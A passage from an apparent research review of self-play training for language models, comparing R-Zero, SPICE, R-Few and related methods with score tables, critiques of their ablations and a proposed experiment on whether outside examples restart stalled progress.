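| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Because the method was the same each time and each kind of document helped most in its own area, the documents must do more than add variety to the prompt. They may supply new facts, or just lead the model to write questions about subjects it already knows but would otherwise have left out.

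The exact margins need checking, ideally with an independent run, because some of the reported scores may be copying errors. In a comparison of proposer rewards, the 11 scores for SPICE with Absolute Zero's reward are identical to those for the whole Absolute Zero system, so that row can't be trusted as a test of the reward alone. In the main results for OctoThinker-8B, seven of SPICE's 11 scores exactly match the best score from another method. One of these matches is on MMLU-Pro, which has thousands of questions, so an exact tie is unlikely.

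### A few thousand human questions: R-Few

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, add a small set of questions and answers to R-Zero. They draw about 2,300 or 11,600 examples (1 or 5 per cent) from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 examples from the web. Their system, R-Few, puts up to five of these in the proposer's prompt at a time. The solver trains on both these examples and the proposer's questions, with extra weight on the human examples.

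The proposer's reward is still R-Zero's, with its even-odds formula and repetition penalty. The paper also describes a term for similarity to the human examples, but its reward formula omits it. The proposer's questions still get their answers by vote.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, average of nine tests | Qwen3-8B, average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
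| R-Few, 1 per cent of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5 per cent of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the larger model, R-Few did about as well as General-Reasoner, an existing system trained on 20 times as many human examples. With the smaller model, it scored 3.6 points below General-Reasoner.

No ablation removes only the human examples. R-Few also differs from R-Zero in giving the proposer a warm-up on the output format and in choosing medium-difficulty questions as training goes on. Removing either one lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 71.0 to 69.1, a drop of more than half its 3.4-point lead over R-Zero. Increasing the human examples from 1 to 5 per cent of the collection, which comes closer to isolating their effect, added 1.6 points for the larger model, but about 0.7 of that came from GPQA-Diamond,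 a test of only 198 questions. The comparison also lacks a solver trained on the 11,600 examples alone, so it's unclear how much self-play added beyond what the examples provided.

The examples seem to keep the proposer from drifting. In R-Zero, the questions' score for word-pair variety fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It rose again later, but only as the questions became extremely long. In R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable.

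Yu, Mou and colleagues found a similar effect in models that they prompted but didn't train. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced the most varied set of 1,000 requests, with a Vendi score of 12.0. The best method that used a pool of 175 human-written instructions as seeds scored 29.1. Examples in the prompt can therefore widen the range of questions without any change to the reward.

The subject of the examples also matters, as it did for SPICE's documents. When Yu, Liang and colleagues took human examples from one subject at a time, the largest gains tended to be in that subject. Mathematical examples helped across the widest range of subjects.

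### Real target problems

Outside material can also be the problems one wants the model to solve. *GASP* (2026) uses real target problems to guide self-play in coding. The clearest evidence for this approach comes from Bailey and colleagues' ablation in Lean, which changed only the proposer's prompt. Self-play beat ordinary reinforcement learning only when the prompt included a target problem.

That isolates the effect of the prompt better than the experiments with SPICE or R-Few do. But the test counted proofs of those targets, so it shows that giving the proposer targets directs practice towards them. It doesn't show that a proposer without targets could no longer write useful questions.

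SOAR and CompassPlay put target problems in the reward instead of the prompt. Targets contain much less text than 20,000 documents, and the solver may already have the knowledge to solve them. If the targets help anyway, the closed loop may be limited by a lack of direction rather than by having nothing left to learn.

### Size, family and length of training

Larger models might need outside material less, since they know more to begin with. SPICE's results suggest this, as its lead over R-Zero was 5.4 points for the smaller Qwen model and 2.4 for the larger, and 4.9 and 2.5 for the Llama-derived OctoThinker models. But R-Few's lead over R-Zero was slightly bigger for the larger model, at 3.0 points compared with 2.5 for the smaller. All these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so any trend may not continue in the far larger models that leading companies train.

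Evidence across model families is also limited. R-Few used only Qwen models, as did the experiments on epiplexity. Tool-R0 improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 4.4 points, about as much as it improved the Qwen model of that size, but that result comes from the three-round runs.

Most training runs were short. R-Few's solver trained for 100 steps, and Tool-R0's longest runs lasted 250. Bailey and colleagues' system was still solving new theorems after 200 rounds, but it had both a proof checker and target problems. No closed system that lacks both has yet shown steady improvement over a comparably long run. R-Zero, the most tested example, peaks within a few rounds. Its falling label accuracy and repetitive questions could explain the decline even if the model still had plenty to learn.

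### An experiment that could decide it

A useful experiment would start where self-play stops working. Researchers could run a system like Absolute Zero until its test scores level off, then make several copies of the model and continue training each one differently:

- The first copy carries on unchanged.
- The second has real programs from public repositories in the proposer's prompt.
- The third has the same number of programs in its prompt, but the model wrote them itself before self-play began.

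Python would mark every answer, and the reward, the gate and the number of new questions would be the same in all three conditions, so the programs could affect only what the proposer writes. If only the real programs restart progress, the model needed outside information. If the model's own programs work equally well, the proposer had only become stuck in a narrow range of questions. If neither works, the limit is probably the model's size or the training method.

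The tests should measure both accuracy on a single attempt and success within several hundred attempts. If only single-attempt accuracy rose, the solver would have become more reliable at problems it could already solve, whereas more success within several hundred attempts would suggest that it could now solve new ones. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment several times at each of several model sizes, in at least two model families, because the difference between single runs of self-play can be larger than most effects of outside material measured so far.
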